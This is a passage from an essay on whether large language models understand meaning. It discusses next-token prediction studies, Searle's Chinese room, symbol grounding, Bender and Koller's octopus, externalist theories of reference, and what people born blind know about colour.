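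Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, became a well-known source for the low-level description. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, he wrote that a "bare-bones" model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Grzankowski and colleagues took this as a claim that models are just next-token predictors, and asked why anyone should stop at that level. At a lower level, a model only multiplies and adds numbers, but nobody concludes that it doesn't predict tokens, because that would leave out something worth explaining. They think that "just a next-token predictor" leaves out too much as well. If one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball model can say who pitched well in the 1970s but not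 how to whisk an egg.

Grzankowski and colleagues draw a parallel with the "gene's eye view", which explains evolution entirely through competition among genes. Genes have to work together in an organised genome, so an account that mentions only individual genes misses part of what natural selection acts on. They argue that a model similarly uses a large learned network of relations among tokens to produce its text one token at a time, and that an explanation of its abilities has to include this network. This is a good objection to the claim that models "just" predict the next word, but a critic could accept it and still doubt that such a network amounts to understanding.

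Shanahan did not hold the view that they attacked. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he regretted some of his wording and denied that he had meant to reduce models to anything. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, he asks how we should use words such as "belief" and avoids claims about what a model really is. In his view, the word belongs to creatures that change what they say and do after finding something out. A bare model, which turns text into probabilities, does nothing, although he is willing to speak of the knowledge encoded in it. A simple chatbot does behave, but it can't look into a pot to check whether it is full of water. "Belief" needs fewer caveats once a system can process images, fetch web pages or run code, and fewer still if it controls a robot that can look into the pot. The word therefore already needs fewer caveats for a current chatbot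 with a search tool than for the bare model in Shanahan's famous sentence.

### The marks that prediction leaves

The training goal, predicting each token from the ones before it (called "autoregression"), does affect which tasks are hard for language models. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compare its influence to evolution's effect on the human back. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, so humans, who walk upright, are prone to back pain. McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model trained this way would do worse when the right answer was improbable text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference.

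One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Puzzle fans online often hide hints with a shift of 13, known as rot-13. A shift of 2 is no harder to undo, but rot-13 is about 60 times as common in internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from rot-13, but it decoded the same sentence from rot-2 as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

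The probability of the answer also mattered. The researchers took ordinary sentences from a news service, swapped some words for unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words of those sentences to make even less likely ones. One of the swapped sentences was "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. In a separate test it spelled 99.9% of the words correctly, so a general inability to handle the letters inside tokens doesn't explain the difference.

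McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the coded message. It is proportional to how well the message fits that answer, multiplied by how common the answer is as text. Only one answer fits a message in a shift cipher, so how common it is should make no difference. But if the model has only a rough grasp of the cipher, wrong answers also seem to fit a little. Suppose the fit is 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.05 for a wrong one that is 100 times as common. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so the wrong answer is more probable. The researchers claim only that a good predictor should tend to behave as if it did this calculation, not that a model actually carries it out.

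The table gives some of these results, together with later ones for the reasoning model o1:

| Task | Model | Probable answer or common version | Improbable answer or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin or a rare variant of it | GPT-4 | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | o1 | 92% | 47% |
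| Making acronyms from first or second letters | o1 | 100% | 99.9% |

A person who can decode one message has usually grasped a rule that works for every shift and every sentence. GPT-4's uneven results are evidence that it hadn't fully grasped the rule, and they should count against it on an ability-based account of understanding. They don't show that language models can't learn the rule. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for models than others. They deliberately used simple prompts, and asking for step-by-step work can raise the scores.

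*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for o1, whose training had rewarded successful reasoning. Most of the gap between common and rare versions of a task disappeared, but some of it came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning tokens for acronyms made from second letters than for ordinary ones, with almost no difference in accuracy, so its training on text still affected how much reasoning a task took.

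More recent evidence is mixed. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 strings of random letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. Nothing in a random string favours any shift, but each model's answers clearly favoured some over others. This fits the explanation from Bayes' rule. But it is weak evidence of a failure to understand, because people also favour some numbers when they pick one at random. Such a preference does harm only when it outweighs good evidence, as it seems to have done with GPT-4.

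Two studies of programming show how much the conditions of a test matter. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 problems to solve in ordinary programming languages and in five rarely used, deliberately awkward ones. In one of these, Shakespeare, programs are written as dialogue from a play. The researchers found 11 projects tagged with its name on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 684,596 for Python. The best models solved every problem in Python. In the awkward languages, none solved more than about 11%, even with the documentation in the prompt and, in some tests, up to five rounds of corrections. The result seemed to strongly support the view that models can program only in languages they have often seen.

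A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, ran models as agents on the same problems, with tools and a workspace that they kept from one problem to the next. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports that across four of the languages, GPT-5.4, which had also taken part in the earlier tests, now solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3%. Strong agents often turned to metaprogramming, writing a program that writes the required program. Extra runs of the code helped the strong agents but did little for the weaker ones, so trial and error alone can't explain the high scores.

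The strong agents had to work out how to apply the unfamiliar language's rules, even if they kept using languages they already knew, because a program that generates correct code has to follow the rules of the language it generates. The low scores in the first study therefore reflected the test conditions more than a lack of ability, at least in the strongest models.

### When prediction teaches a shortcut

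In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) ask whether next-token training can prevent a model from learning a good plan. They think this is a deeper problem than the one people often raise, which is that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But a model that makes an error while carrying out a good plan has still learned the plan, and software that checks its work and backtracks could correct the error.

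Bachmann and Nagarajan used a puzzle based on a star-shaped map. Several paths lead outwards from the centre, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given destination. This is easy to do backwards, because only one path leads from the destination to the centre. During training, however, the model predicts each step given all the correct earlier ones. After the first step, it can ignore the destination and just look up which place comes next on the map. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and once the model has mastered the shortcut, it learns nothing about looking ahead from the later steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

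The models learned the training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same kind they did about as well as choosing a path at random, which is right about 20% of the time when there are five paths. When the researchers had them write the path backwards, even small models with no earlier training learned the task. Models also learned some of the easier puzzles when the researchers hid the earlier steps during training, so that the model had to work out the whole path from the map. The models could solve the puzzle, but training them to predict each step in the usual order, with the earlier steps visible, kept them from learning how.

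This complicates the lesson of the detective story. A reader only has to look back to predict the culprit's name on the last page, but an author has to choose the culprit before planting the first clue. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that next-token training on novels teaches models to force a resolution onto whatever has already happened, and so to write contrived plots, but they didn't test this. Their experiments used small models and artificial tasks. Keller and Eisenmann report later evidence that a Claude model considers possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse. A reasoning model could also use its hidden text to work backwards from the destination before answering. The star puzzle does show that a model can predict its training text almost perfectly without learning to solve the problem the text is about.

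### What the argument still establishes

The fact that language models predict the next word doesn't prove that they lack understanding, but it weakens one common reason for thinking they have it, which is their fluency. A person who talks fluently about a subject usually has wider knowledge of it. Pretraining directly rewards a model for plausible text, so its fluency is much weaker evidence of understanding.

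The argument also helps in choosing tests. Problems with improbable answers, rare versions of familiar tasks and problems that require planning ahead reveal shallow learning better than the questions people usually ask. A model that does well on them has probably learned more than which words go together. Some critics would accept that but still object that a system trained only on text cannot connect the word "coffee" with coffee.

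## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

"Meaning" can refer to what a sentence means in a language, what a speaker means by it, or what a state inside a person or a machine is about. The first two differ when a tourist in Helsinki who speaks no Finnish tries to order a coffee, but reads out the wrong line of a phrasebook and asks the way to the railway station. The third applies to some cells in the brain's visual system that respond to edges. Many philosophers would say that the cells' activity represents edges, although nobody is using it to communicate. So a critic who says that a chatbot's word "coffee" has no meaning could be denying that the word refers to coffee, that anything inside the model is about coffee, or that anyone intends to say something by it.

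### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, though this isn't stated in the story.

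Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's job in Chinese himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules, in English, for matching some shapes with others. To the people outside, the batches are a story and some questions, and the shapes he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. To him they are all squiggles. The argument runs:

1. A person could carry out the program without understanding any Chinese.
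2. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that this person lacks.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle wrote that the symbols in a computer have "only a syntax but no semantics", that is, rules of arrangement without meaning. He still thought machines could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does, and he allowed that one made of other materials might too. But he claimed that such a machine would understand because of its physical powers to produce a mind, not because it followed a certain program. He left it to science to find out what those powers are, so his argument gives no test for whether particular hardware has them.

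Researchers at Berkeley gave what Searle called the systems reply. They said the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The computer scientist John McCarthy responded in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr Jekyll, after the two characters who share a body in Robert Louis Stevenson's story. He argued that Mr Hyde doesn't understand Chinese but Dr Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. Searle had already considered a similar reply. He wrote that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while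 the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle comes after which. In his view, the only reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding is that it gives good answers, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough.

McCarthy is right that one of Searle's steps is unsafe. Searle infers that the process doesn't understand because it is part of a man who doesn't. But a process can differ from the host that runs it, as when a laptop imitates an old games console and the imitation crashes while the laptop keeps working. Searle's appeal to intuition is also weaker for a modern model than for Schank's program. At one multiplication a second, the man would need more than 5,000 years to work through GPT-3's weights for a single token. Few of us have reliable intuitions about a process on that scale, though Searle could fairly reply that speed makes no difference to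 the principle. A reader's verdict will probably depend on whether they accept functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies this theory as the argument's wider target.

A group at Yale proposed the robot reply, which said that a computer would understand if it were put inside a robot with a television camera and working arms and legs. Searle answered that adding causal links with the world gives up the idea that understanding is only a matter of handling symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. If he is right, a chatbot would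 gain no understanding from cameras or a body. The Chinese room argument is therefore about computation in general and would apply equally to a model that had never learned from text.

### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted much of this but thought that links with the world could supply what was missing. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and not just for the people who read its output. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. A learner who starts with nothing but the dictionary never reaches a word they already understand, because every definition leads only to more definitions. At least some symbols must therefore get their meaning from something other than symbols.

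Harnad's solution was to connect the names of categories to sensory input. A system would store images of things and learn which features sort them into kinds. It could then combine those names to learn new ones, much as someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

Text is more informative than the dictionary example suggests. In 1952 Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from ancient Crete and Greece, without any bilingual text. He worked out from patterns in the tablets which signs were related, then guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite a similar result for machines. Researchers took word vectors learned separately from texts in two languages and aligned them well enough to translate, without a list of matching words. Neither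 case refutes Harnad, because Ventris knew Greek and had seen towns, and the translation program only connected words with other words. But both suggest that a system that had learned the relations among words might need to link very few of them to the world to determine what the rest mean.

Harnad's solution has a more basic difficulty. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that linking the word "dog" with a stored image of a dog links one representation with another. We still have to explain what makes the image an image of dogs. Searle's man in the robot faces the same difficulty, since the camera only gives him more symbols. A language model's vectors differ from the arbitrary symbols that Harnad had in mind, because they reflect how people use the words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem remains, because the numbers in these vectors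 are still connected only to other numbers.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned the discussion to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and message each other by undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself.

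Bender and Koller define "form" as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or pulses in a cable, and "meaning" as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. What the speaker intends usually concerns something outside language. They argue that nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only forms, so it cannot learn meaning, however many messages it intercepts, and neither can a model trained only on form.

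They also expected the octopus to be found out when a message called for knowledge of unfamiliar things, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the change. This version is harder to refute, but it no longer includes the prediction that the octopus's behaviour will expose it. Anyone who relies on it has to persuade us that the messages mean nothing even if every one is helpful, much as Block's table machine was supposed to lack intelligence despite its sensible conversation.

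Piantadosi and Hill argue that receiving only forms doesn't necessarily prevent a learner from discovering what lies behind them. Astronomers can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the Moon's position, because gravity produced the movements they measured. People's concepts likewise produced the text, so a learner might work back from it to something like those concepts. They also cite a result from physics in which a record of one changing quantity was enough to reconstruct the shape of a system that varied in several dimensions. Another of their examples is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts how proteins fold. It often leaves a space of the right shape for a zinc ion, although it never received any information about zinc ions. These examples show that incomplete data can reveal a hidden cause, but they don't guarantee that text reveals enough about the things it describes,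 such as coconuts.

Bender and Koller imagined a system that learns from Java programs, without any record of what the programs do, and then has to run one. Other researchers raised a similar objection, pointing out that public Java code includes tests, which state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could conceivably learn what Java means from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They counted the tests as partial grounding, not as mere form.

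That concession makes it hard to say what counts as "form". A test is a line of text, and ordinary writing is full of similar lines. A recipe may list the steps for making caramel and then describe what happens if the sugar gets too hot. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the letter "c". A language model can't see the letter's shape, but it can read that "c" is round like a circle with a piece missing. Reading this is not the same as seeing the letter, but Zimmerman and colleagues see no obvious limit to how close such descriptions could come to it.

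Bender and Koller's argument assumes that the learner receives only the form of language, which is less true of today's chatbots than it was of the models of 2020. Many developers now train models on images as well as text, and post-training adds ratings and automatic checks of their answers. Even if the argument is sound, it would apply directly only to a model trained without any of this. Some philosophers think it fails even for such a model, because a word can refer to something the speaker has never had any contact with.

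### How "Peano" refers to Peano

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts a comparison from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants crossing the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke texts you the same sentence. The ants' pattern only looks like a sentence, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Yet the only sentence Luke has ever read about Peano made the same mistake, so he has no substantial true information about Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel.

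Luke's word refers to Peano because of where Luke got it. This is a case of externalism, the view that what a word is about depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. Saul Kripke, Putnam and Tyler Burge developed it in the 1970s. The earlier example of Napoleon fits Kripke's account, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) summarises. Parents name a baby, the name passes from speaker to speaker, and each later use refers to the same person as long as every speaker along the way has preserved the reference.

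Putnam extended the idea to kinds of things. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had named. In another of Putnam's examples, a person who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with "elm", because they rely on experts to say which trees those are. Burge described a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is mistaken, but he can be mistaken about arthritis only because his word already refers to it.

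Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. They argue that the strings in a model's training text have a history that connects them to what they refer to. People wrote "Peano" because other people had used the name, in a chain that leads back to the man. If the model counts as a member of the community that uses the name, its word refers to Peano too, whether or not the model has access to that history. This is their reply to sceptics who say that models receive only strings of symbols, which don't by themselves determine what they refer to.

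The argument depends on whether a language model can belong to a linguistic community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. Membership might require drawing normal inferences, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". This should be relatively easy for models, because it only involves connections between words. Membership might also require intending to use a word as others do. The relevant intention can't be to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. A more plausible version requires only an implicit aim of using the word as one's community does, which a small child can have without being able to talk about reference. It is much less clear whether a language model has even this aim.

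Their last example is a man called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages from his brain activity. He eventually writes messages like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would say that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and is referring to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and we readily believe that he intends something by his words.

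*Making AI Intelligible*, by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, also argues that AI systems' words can refer, but says the standard theories of reference need changes to remove their bias towards human speakers. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald deny that language models belong to our linguistic communities, but think the models' words refer anyway, because their output depends on the intelligibility of the text they learned from.

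If any of these arguments works, critics are wrong to say that a chatbot's "coffee" isn't about coffee. But a model could still refer to coffee, tides or arthritis without understanding any of them, just as Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke knows almost nothing about him.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill think the octopus argument goes wrong earlier, by treating reference as the key to meaning. We understand many terms that refer to nothing anyone could point at, such as "justice", or to things that can't exist, such as a "perpetual motion machine". There is no King of San Francisco, but we can still work out that he would probably live in a grand part of the city. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, yet people once used the two names without knowing this, so the meaning of each must include more than the planet.

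They argue that the same is true of quite ordinary objects. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only as an online record. An intelligent species of ant might use scents as stamps. We recognise all of these as stamps by their role in getting letters delivered. Philosophers call this view of meaning conceptual role theory. Physics offers another example:

f = m × a

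where f is force, m is mass and a is acceleration. Most people can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can still use the equation to think about both.

The theory suits language models, which learn from relations between words. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Piantadosi and Hill claim that a model has part of the meaning of "postage stamp" once it has learned that people attach stamps to letters so that the letters can be delivered. Whether it has learned this depends on how its internal states relate to one another. The octopus lacks some of what "coconut" means to us, such as how a coconut looks, so it couldn't pick one out. But the word "water" had meaning for people who didn't know that water is H₂O, even though they couldn't have picked it out by its chemistry.

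Relations alone may leave too much open, however. Electrical engineers use the equation

V = I × R

where V is voltage, I is current and R is resistance. It has exactly the same form as the equation for force. Someone who knew only that one quantity equals the product of two others couldn't tell whether the subject was force or voltage. A defender can answer that a real network of concepts contains far more relations, and that force is connected with pushing and voltage with batteries. This narrows the possibilities a great deal, but Twin Earth suggests that it doesn't always reduce them to one, because "water" has the same role on both planets and refers to different liquids.

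*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory that bases meaning on inference needs some contact with the world, as when someone points to an animal and says "this is a cat". Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that relations could fix the whole meaning of a word such as "and", which stands for nothing in the world, but not the whole meaning of words for things.

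Piantadosi and Hill can accept some of this, since they treat reference as one aspect of meaning that matters for some concepts and not others. The two approaches may also be more similar than they seem. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), if a model's states do refer to things, they do so because people's use of words to refer has left traces in the relations between words, and training turns those traces into stable relations between numbers.

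### What makes an internal state about something

A word could refer to coffee through the history of English while nothing inside the model was about coffee. Coelho Mollo and Millière are concerned with the internal states. They complain that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the concept "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
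| Sensorimotor | Stored sights and sounds of dogs |
| Relational | Other concepts, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

Of the five kinds of grounding, only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other four connect them to more representations. Drawing on theories that philosophers developed for animal minds, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that an internal state must meet two conditions to be about something. It must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and it must have the function of carrying that information. A state acquires this function if evolution, learning or training preserved the state because the information was useful.

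The second condition makes mistakes possible. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by doing so, and a heart that stops pumping is failing at that function. Similarly, cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges. When an optical illusion makes them respond where there is no edge, they represent the scene wrongly. Smoke has no such function, so it can't be wrong about fire.

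Language models plausibly meet the first condition, because the world affects what people write and that text affects the model. This link is indirect, but so are many of the links between people and the things they think about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training to satisfy the second condition. When raters choose the more accurate answers, training preserves internal states that help the model answer accurately. Those states acquire the function of tracking the facts, even if the model sometimes makes things up, just as an edge detector keeps its function when an illusion triggers it wrongly.

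They argue more cautiously that pretraining can sometimes do the same. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation. Their main example is a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and came to represent the state of the board. They expect this to happen only in limited areas, since most text doesn't follow strict rules as Othello does.

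The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that post-training, a fairly minor procedure, could determine whether a model's states are about anything, when pretraining produces most of the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have meaning is a separate question from how impressive the system is. Simple animals have states that represent their surroundings, whereas a complex machine might have none. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept the strange consequence that if a copy of a trained model arose by chance, its states would represent nothing until it had some training of its own.

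Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this theory of functions owes its credibility to animals, which evolution selected for success at things like feeding and fleeing. Developers select language models for producing suitable language, so on this view any link with the world belongs to the human raters, and the model has it only through them. This is a serious objection for RLHF, because raters reward what they believe to be true, and an internal state that tracks what raters will believe could do as well in training as one that tracks the facts. The objection has less force when the reward comes from running a program to see whether it works, since that doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. But such checks exist mainly for code and mathematics, and we can learn little from them about everyday subjects such as coffee.

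The two conditions may also be too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a 2026 blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple automatic controllers so that they guide successful behaviour. Searle objected in a similar way to McCarthy's claim that thermostats could have beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that quite simple devices represent things, because they don't claim that a system with such states has a mind or understands anything.

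Their theory also implies that a model's states can be about the world without cameras or a body, and that adding these isn't enough to make them so. If a robot uses a language model only to turn spoken requests into commands, the model gains no new connection to what the robot touches. The 2026 post describes newer robot systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, as more interesting because their training combines images, movements and language, and so can preserve states because they help the robot act successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states might represent features of the world for which people have no concepts, and which no English word matches.

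### Chatbot speech as make-believe

A tourist in Helsinki can mean to order coffee even if his Finnish sentence means something else. It is harder to say whether a chatbot means anything by its sentences. Piantadosi and Hill distinguish two kinds of intention. The first is when words come from an internal state that has the meaning they express, which they think language models have to the extent that their states have conceptual roles. The second is when a speaker chooses words to achieve something. Piantadosi and Hill think models probably do some implicit planning of this kind, though less than people do. Planning what to write still falls short of the intention Bender and Koller had in mind, which is wanting another person to recognise what one is trying to say.

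In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), Fintan Mallory argues that chatbots' output is literally meaningless, because they have no communicative intentions and don't follow the conventions of a language. When we read it as speech, we are taking part in a kind of make-believe, but we can still learn from it. The philosopher Kendall Walton described a similar game in which someone says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener learns where to find the town on a map without believing that Italy is a boot.

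Mallory's account explains how people can say that a chatbot "told" them something without believing that anyone spoke. His claim that the chatbot's words are literally meaningless is more doubtful, because Mandelkern and Linzen may be right that words can refer with little or no help from the speaker's intentions. Pretending that Italy is a boot helps people find Crotone because Italy really has that shape. Similarly, a chatbot's answers are useful only if they reliably correspond to the facts. When they do, part of the reason may be that some of the model's internal states carry information about the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue.

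Mallory could therefore be right that nobody is speaking when a chatbot recommends a coffee, even if the word "coffee" refers to coffee and some state inside the model represents it. Such a model might still know very little about how coffee smells or tastes.

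## Concepts learned through the senses and concepts learned from text

A one-year-old handles cups long before she can say "cup". She grips them, drinks from them and finds out that a full one spills when she tips it. The adults around her use the word for cups of many colours and sizes, which helps her work out that the word has to do with shape and drinking, not with the blue plastic of her own cup. A language model trained only on text has to learn about cups from sentences.

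Colour words are harder for children, even sighted ones. A child sees yellow things, never yellow on its own, and any scene contains many shades at once. Young children say "yellow banana", but *The Enigma of Number* explains that they can't yet pick out an unfamiliar object by its colour. It adds that blind children use colour words in much the same way. For a while, a sighted child knows which words "yellow" goes with but not which things are yellow. Critics of language models think that a model trained on text never gets beyond this stage.

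### Embodied concepts and abstract codes

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1999 that concepts consist largely of traces of perception and action. On this embodied account, a person who thinks about a cup partly re-creates the experience of seeing one, gripping it and drinking from it. On the rival account, the brain translates sensory input into an abstract code not tied to any one sense. The vectors that Piantadosi and colleagues propose as a format for concepts could serve as such a code. A learner might acquire concepts from language alone if they are abstract codes, but a text-only model can't have the human concept of a cup if that concept consists of re-created experience.

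Brain scans seem to support Barsalou's view. Sentences about actions activate the motor cortex, which controls movement, and words for colours activate areas that process colour, according to *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*. But this activity might be a by-product of understanding, much as thinking of a lemon can make someone's mouth water. Re-creating an experience could be necessary for having a concept, help without being necessary, or contribute nothing.

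Studying people who lack a sense is one way to test whether concepts depend on sensory experience. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that people born blind talk just like sighted people and show no obvious gaps in their concepts. Aristotle, by contrast, thought that nobody could think without mental images.

Blind people still have touch, hearing and a body. A text-only model has none of these, but makes up for it with an enormous amount of text. A child receives under 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about that much language. PaLM 2 was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, or about 2.7 trillion words at the usual three-quarters of a word per token, which is at least 27,000 times as many. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues,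 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. A match between a model's concepts and ours can therefore show that text contains the necessary information, but not that a child could extract it from the much smaller amount of language she hears.

### What people born blind know about colour

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, cite evidence against the philosopher John Locke's view that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Locke thought such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow but suppose that "yellow" meant the flower's texture. Yet Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. *Consensus Paper* reports that many blind adults know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle.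 Some early research found less precise knowledge. Marmor (1978) describes results in which blind people grouped colours into two broad clusters, warm and cool, and their judgements varied a good deal between people.

Armin Saysani and colleagues asked 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people to rate nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and clean to dirty. In *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan reanalysed the data and found the two groups' ratings very similar. Both groups tended to rate red as hot and blue as cold. Blind people agreed with one another less than sighted people did, scoring 0.35 compared with 0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

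To find out how anyone could learn this from language, van Paridon and Lupyan trained a simple word-vector program on American fiction. They measured, for example, whether its vector for "blue" was nearer to "cold" or to "hot", and these positions helped predict the ratings of both groups. They then deleted parts of the text and trained the program again. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour and a word from the scales, such as "red hot", made no measurable difference. The predictions got worse when they removed sentences with words that people had named as links, such as "ice" for blue and cold. This cut 31% of the text but weakened the predictions more than another deletion that cut 80%, so the loss of text alone can't explain the result. A blind listener could learn that blue is a cold colour by hearing about blue ice and cold ice, without anyone saying so.

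Associations like these may be weaker without sight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who lost their sight early also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less so than sighted people.

Kim and colleagues tested what sighted people and people born blind know about how animals look. They gave 20 adults from each group cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The correlation between the two groups' sortings was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

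This order is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions, because colour was the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour groups in a word or two but gave long and varied labels for shapes. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. This kind of inference helps little with colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

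Another possibility is that sighted people rarely mention the colours of animals, so blind people have few descriptions to remember. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) made a similar argument in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk about animals' colours less than their shapes, but they hadn't measured how often people mention either.

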